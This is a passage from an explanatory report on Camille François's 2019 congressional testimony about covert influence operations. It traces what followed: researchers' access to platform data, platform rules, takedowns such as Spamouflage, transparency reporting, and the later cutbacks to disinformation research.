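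She also wanted strong protection for privacy. She cited as a warning Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. An academic had built the app, so a careless exemption for researchers could allow the same thing again. She pointed out that data about a disinformation campaign also covers many real people who followed or replied to fake accounts, and that they deserve privacy too. Farid added that European data protection law had made sharing much harder for companies, though he thought they sometimes overstated the conflict between privacy and security.

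Her last requirement was that the data be complete. Platforms were sharing data "in a completely haphazard way", choosing when to release it, what to include and which format to use. Graphika had built a searchable database because the original releases were so hard to use. When a case mattered to national security, François wanted some way to ensure that investigators had all the data, since a partial collection that looks complete can mislead people about what to prepare for.

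At the hearing, she said regulation had a part to play, but she didn't say who should decide which researchers qualify or who could check that a company had handed over everything.

### How Twitter opened its data and closed it again

When François testified, Twitter came closest to what she wanted. It had opened its archive to the public in October 2018. By early 2022 it had released 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts and nine terabytes of images and video. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, it replaced names and other identifying details with codes, in case it had included a real person by mistake. Researchers could apply for the data without these replacements.

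In October 2021, François and douek called Twitter's archive the only one of its kind, but they described its limits. Twitter included only operations that it could reliably link to a state, which left out many of the commercial and domestic campaigns that François had warned Congress about. It had also added nothing to the archive for about eight months, although it was still removing state-backed accounts.

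Researchers have kept using the old files. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) covers 26 of the campaigns, which Twitter attributed to 16 state actors. It adds comparison data that the researchers had to put together themselves, because an archive of removed accounts can't show how those accounts differ from genuine ones. The files also contain each account's whole timeline, so a hijacked account's record can include posts unrelated to the campaign.

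Twitter stopped releasing datasets to the public in 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company that October. It moved them to a Moderation Research Consortium, whose members had to apply and sign a data agreement. Members could see the data without the codes, and Twitter planned to add campaigns with no link to a state. But the consortium excluded anyone whose main job was in industry or government, which would rule out staff at a company like Graphika.

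The consortium barely got started. Dang (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law*, that it had accepted about 50 researchers by the time Musk took over Twitter and that at least a dozen more datasets were on the way. Twitter released the data on the six midterm networks on 26 October 2022, and Musk completed his purchase the next day. Nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium then left. By January 2023, two members said they had received nothing for at least two months.

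X's web page about the consortium describes it as still running and offers the 2018 to 2022 archive for download. The page is outdated, though, because it still advertises free academic access to X's programming interface (API), which lets software request posts in bulk.

X told researchers in February 2023 that it would end that free access. According to The Japan Times (2023), the most important tool had given them about 10 million tweets a month, and its loss contributed to researchers cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies. Some of those studies were about the spread of false information during the war in Gaza. Eady and colleagues needed both bulk access to posts and a published list of Russian accounts for their study, so repeating it for a later election would be much harder.

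Facebook had never offered a public archive like Twitter's, but it owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers and journalists which public posts were spreading. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which is open to academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms. Meta told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was working with a data consortium at the University of Michigan to share public data while protecting privacy.

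### From voluntary access to legal rights

The subcommittee that heard François returned to the subject on 28 September 2021 with *The Disinformation Black Box*, a hearing entirely about researchers' access to social media data. One witness was Laura Edelson of New York University, whose account Facebook had disabled the month before in a dispute over how her team collected data on political adverts.

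Members of Congress have proposed making access compulsory. In 2022, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Sean Casten of Illinois introduced the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, which would have required platforms to provide data to academic researchers. The House never voted on it. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2022 and again in June 2023. Under that bill, researchers would have sent proposals to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have had to supply data for those the foundation approved. Both versions lapsed when their Congress ended.

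The European Union has gone further with Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to share data with qualifying researchers. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, academics have also been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it can order the company to provide the data. A platform may object if disclosure would reveal trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

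This gives academics much of what François asked for, with independent vetting to prevent another Cambridge Analytica. It does less for commercial investigators, because both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests. The research must also concern risks to the EU, so someone studying an American election might not qualify. Even when a regulator orders a company to hand over data, it may not be able to tell whether the data is complete.

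Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. This was the first time the Commission had formally found a company in breach of the Act, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reported. X is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

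In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the Act's list of very large services, counting ChatGPT as a search engine. This could eventually let academics check some of what OpenAI says about how influence operations use its models. Bruns (2026) describes Article 40 as "helpful, but not a perfect solution" in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes from a September conference on search engines.

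On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. DiResta thinks it overlaps with the data centre campaign that OpenAI had exposed in June. X named no accounts and released no dataset, so outsiders lack the data to check these claims. Even so, some politicians were soon citing the bots as the source of American opposition to data centres.

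Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked part of the story. He noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps data from suspended accounts (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X's announcement about the bot farm had 3.2 million views. X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had been posting.

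## What did she ask of platforms and government, and what has been done?

François asked for more than better data. When Gonzalez asked what the platforms should do differently, she called the answer "quite simple": clearer rules, more aggressive action and more transparency. Gonzalez hoped the companies would act on their own, because he doubted that Congress would "get it right". Congress has mostly left these decisions to the companies, so they have also been free to reverse them.

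### Clearer rules

François told Gonzalez that some platforms still had no rule against governments using their services to manipulate and deceive people. She went further in her ABC paper, writing that no major platform's terms explicitly prohibited governments from running covert influence campaigns.

The companies could already remove such accounts under other rules. In August 2019 Twitter published an archive of 936 accounts that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed operation about Hong Kong. According to DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives* (2019), the accounts had broken Twitter's rules on manipulation, which covered offenses including spam, fake accounts and ban evasion. But rules like these work best against clumsy operators, because an intelligence service with a few convincing personas might never do anything that looks like spam.

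Twitter also stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media that month. François called this a precedent but expected Twitter to have trouble telling state-controlled outlets from independent public broadcasters. Some governments hide their ownership of news outlets, as the Kremlin did with Baltnews, a network of news sites.

Facebook adopted an explicit rule on 21 October 2019, less than four weeks after the hearing, though nothing in its announcement connects the two. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) introduced a category called "Foreign or Government Interference" for foreign efforts to manipulate debate in another country and government operations against a country's own citizens. Facebook would remove everything on its platform connected to such an operation and to the people and organisations behind it, and would announce the removal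 at the time. For domestic campaigns with no government behind them, it would remove the accounts, pages and groups directly involved, and usually include the campaign in a regular report.

This was close to what François wanted. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy still bans foreign interference, but it no longer includes the separate ban on government interference that earlier versions contained. Meta probably dropped that ban in December 2025, when it announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was simplifying these rules.

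Facebook still prohibits covert government campaigns under its general ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior, which applies to everyone. But the policy defines foreign interference as operators in one country targeting an audience in another, so it no longer has a separate category for governments that deceive their own citizens. Gleicher had described such operations as "particularly egregious". Meta also removed wording that banned misleading people about how popular something is, which was central to François's idea of deceptive behavior. That removal may matter less in practice, because Meta's separate spam policy covers bought engagement.

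Farid wanted to apply François's three demands to internet infrastructure companies too. He said they should publish their rules, enforce them consistently and explain what they were doing. Gonzalez had asked about Cloudflare, an infrastructure company that had dropped a website as a client. Farid thought it was dangerous for a chief executive to remove a site because he disliked the people running it.

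### Firmer enforcement

In their written statement, François and Nimmo give an example of weak enforcement. Before the 2016 election, Russian operators ran a Twitter account that claimed to be an unofficial voice of the Tennessee Republican Party. They had registered it with a Russian mobile number, yet it stayed up after three complaints from the real party.

By 2019 the large companies were looking for such accounts, but François told Gonzalez that many campaigns still went undetected. She mentioned the report on Hong Kong that her team had published the day before. *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described a network that was still posting well into September, after Twitter, Facebook and YouTube had removed related accounts in August.

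The team began with the tweets Twitter had published after its August takedown. Several accounts repeatedly linked to a YouTube channel called Rumor Shredder, which attacked Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese billionaire. The team searched YouTube for the channel's headlines and found other channels reposting its videos. They then searched Twitter and Facebook for links to those videos and found more accounts. Most mixed political posts with cats, landscapes and TikTok clips, so the team named the network "Spamouflage Dragon".

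The operators seem to have bought or hijacked many of their accounts in a hurry. A YouTube channel called "Michael Welsh" had more than 796,000 views, almost all for episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British comedy. After posting nothing for more than two years, the channel uploaded a video that supported Hong Kong's extradition law and got 45 views.

The network had so few viewers that it is better evidence of gaps in enforcement than of danger. Data from one company also led investigators to accounts on two others, which illustrates why François paired enforcement with transparency.

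Further takedowns briefly drove the network into hiding. In *Spamouflage Goes to America*, Nimmo, François and colleagues found that it had returned in early 2020 to praise China's response to Covid-19. In June it began posting videos in English that attacked American policy. One repurposed channel had received over 150,000 views for two films it posted in 2016, but only 472 for 38 new videos. By Graphika's fourth report, the network had rebuilt itself after repeated takedowns and reached some real users for the first time, including influencers in Latin America and Pakistan. In August 2023 Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

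Meta now accepts that removal has limits, writing in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." The people behind Doppelganger, which Meta calls the most persistent Russian influence operation it tracks, responded to years of pressure by adding smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta also acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for use once they looked old enough to be trusted. These appear to be stock for the market in fake accounts that François had described.

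François and Nimmo also warned that operators were moving to smaller platforms that lacked the ability, and sometimes the will, to stop them. They had documented one Russian operation on more than 30 platforms. François and douek later cited Parler and Gab as unwilling platforms because both refused to remove operations that independent researchers had reported to them. Large companies can share leads with small platforms that want help, but they can do little about those that don't. A campaign that leaves Facebook for a smaller site may also look like a success for Facebook in the company's own figures.

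### More transparency

François's third demand was that platforms disclose more about what they found and removed. She and douek examined the resulting reports in their 2021 article. Public anger over 2016 had pushed each company to disclose, but nobody had planned a common system. The counts below come from Disinfodex, a public database of disinformation campaigns that the article used.

| Company | Its term | What it published | Campaigns disclosed by 31 August 2021 |
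|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Monthly reports with numbers and some examples; data for selected researchers | 157 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | A quarterly bulletin with a sentence or two on each campaign and no data | 65 |
| Twitter | Information operations | An archive of posts and accounts from state-linked operations | 38 |
| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | A section in a quarterly security report | 3 |

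These totals can't show which company had the biggest problem or worked hardest, because the companies counted different things. Google had never defined its category precisely. TikTok had borrowed Facebook's term without explaining what it meant or publishing regular reports. Even so, members of Congress praised Facebook, Google and Twitter for tackling "coordinated inauthentic behavior", as if it were an objective technical category.

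The same campaign could therefore appear in one company's reports but not in another's. Facebook disclosed two domestic American campaigns, one linked to the conservative group Turning Point USA and the other to Roger Stone, an ally of Donald Trump. Both had used several platforms, but neither appeared in Google's or Twitter's disclosures. Google and Twitter disclosed Spamouflage, but as of 2021 it had not appeared in Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior.

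François and douek also argued that voluntary reporting creates bad incentives. A company decides whether a campaign counts as spam or as an influence operation, so it can pick the label that suits its reputation. Openness can also bring criticism. After the Turning Point case, people asked why Facebook and Twitter had not acted sooner, while Google avoided criticism by not revealing whether it had investigated. Researchers have a reason to prefer the more serious label, "influence operation", because it brings their work more attention.

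Governments can use the system too. Facebook removed a network that people associated with the French military had used to target audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic. Politico then revealed that the French government had been sending Facebook evidence about Russian disinformation in Africa. France may have been right about the Russians, but it was asking Facebook to remove a rival's accounts while people linked to its own military ran fake ones.

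By 2021 François and douek thought the companies were losing interest. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) had begun a series in October 2020 on deception that did not qualify for Facebook's main category, but a year later there had been no second report. Twitter, Facebook and Tumblr had also told users when they had interacted with Russian accounts, and Twitter notified about 1.4 million people, but all three soon stopped. François, who describes herself as passionate about such warnings, could find no published account of whether they had worked.

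Meta still publishes takedown reports, but it moved from monthly to quarterly reports, and in 2026 to two a year. The company said this would align its transparency reports with the EU's Digital Services Act, a law meant to increase transparency. Its August 2026 report is still detailed, and describes covert operations from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Meta also publishes technical clues that help other investigators find related accounts. Meta says approved researchers can study data from removed networks in an archive inside the Meta Content Library. TikTok has also begun publishing reports on the covert networks it removes.

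### Fake popularity as a consumer problem

François told Beyer that people often overlooked consumer protection law. She reasoned that advertisers who pay for fake clicks are cheated customers. Farid had just explained that platforms might tolerate fake accounts because the accounts add to the user and engagement figures that attract advertisers. Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, pointed out that Twitter's share price had fallen by about 8.5% after it removed 70 million suspicious accounts in two months.

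This approach is attractive because a regulator only has to judge whether someone has passed off fake popularity as real, not anyone's political opinions. In her paper, François discussed California's "Bot Law", which prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law would not apply to a troll farm whose staff typed every message themselves.

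The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, soon took up part of the problem. In October 2019 it settled its first case over fake social media influence, against Devumi, a company that had sold fake followers, views and likes. In August 2024 it adopted a rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. The rule also bans selling fake followers or engagement if the seller knew or should have known they were fake and buyers could use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. Buyers can break the rule too, but only if their purpose is commercial.

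The rule therefore lets the FTC act against some of the suppliers François worried about. It does much less about their political clients, and the FTC will struggle to collect fines from bot sellers abroad.

### Deterring foreign governments

Waltz doubted that defence alone would work. He asked whether the United States should show Russia and Iran that it could interfere in their politics too, and compared this to nuclear deterrence. François replied that deterrence was partly cyber policy, so government had a role. She cited US Cyber Command, which had targeted the Internet Research Agency around the 2018 midterm elections.

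Waltz called that active defence and pressed her on offence, including whether the United States should engage in disinformation itself. François neither endorsed nor ruled out the idea, but warned that nobody knew how much such actions would contribute to escalation. She preferred to find campaigns, shut them down and show the public how they worked, because exposure makes them harder to run.

Spamouflage and Doppelganger suggest that she was right that exposure makes these operations harder to run, but that a determined operator may continue anyway. Exposure also warns the targets and gives investigators clues for next time. As the French case illustrates, a government that retaliates covertly and is caught running fake accounts has a weaker case against everyone else's.

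### Building a research field

François and Nimmo called for "a unified, forceful response by the whole of society". They described the study of information operations as a new field that needed funding and shared infrastructure. They wanted historians, psychologists, sociologists and political scientists to work with computer scientists, using common methods and ethical principles. At the hearing, François compared a covert campaign to a submarine, which can be found only with sophisticated sensors that improve as fast as the methods of hiding. Beyer asked how large the budget should be and whether legislation was needed. François recommended a government-wide effort but gave no figure.

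The field grew after her testimony. In 2020 Graphika joined the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington and DFRLab in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to platforms. In 2021 the National Science Foundation began funding a group of projects on trust and authenticity online. That October the Stanford observatory launched an academic journal, whose first issue included François and douek's article.

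This cooperation also became the main target of critics. The First Amendment prevents the government from censoring lawful speech, but officials can ask a platform to remove it, or pass the request through researchers. Critics argue that a company facing possible regulation may not feel free to refuse. The request needs no court order, and the person who wrote the post may never learn that an official was involved. François and douek noted that platforms' reports on government takedown requests typically leave out informal tips. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, strengthened the critics' case in August 2024 when he wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured the company to remove Covid-19 content, including humour and satire.

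The researchers replied that they had only reported posts, and that the platforms had made their own decisions. By the Election Integrity Partnership's own count, platforms had labelled, removed or restricted only about 35% of the links it sent them. Researchers also argued that the First Amendment protects their work, including what they tell platforms.

The critics' argument is much weaker when a platform removes fake accounts run by a foreign government, the cooperation François had praised after the 2018 midterms. It is stronger when the posts are Americans' own opinions about an election or a vaccine, because someone has to judge the content. François had warned in her paper about regulation that requires such judgments.

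The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case brought by two states and five social media users. On 26 June 2024 the court ruled against them by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. They had not shown a clear enough link between particular officials' actions and the platforms' moderation of their posts, and the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown such a link and that officials had unlawfully coerced Facebook.

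By then the field was already shrinking. The Stanford Internet Observatory had faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, and in June 2024 news broke that Stanford was letting key staff go and ending the observatory's election work. The university denied that it was dismantling the group. Federal support fell away soon afterwards:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor office in April 2025.
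- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse.
- The National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and disinformation in April 2025. It said it would not support work that could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech.

The foundation's decision sits awkwardly with its duties under the deepfake research law of 2020.
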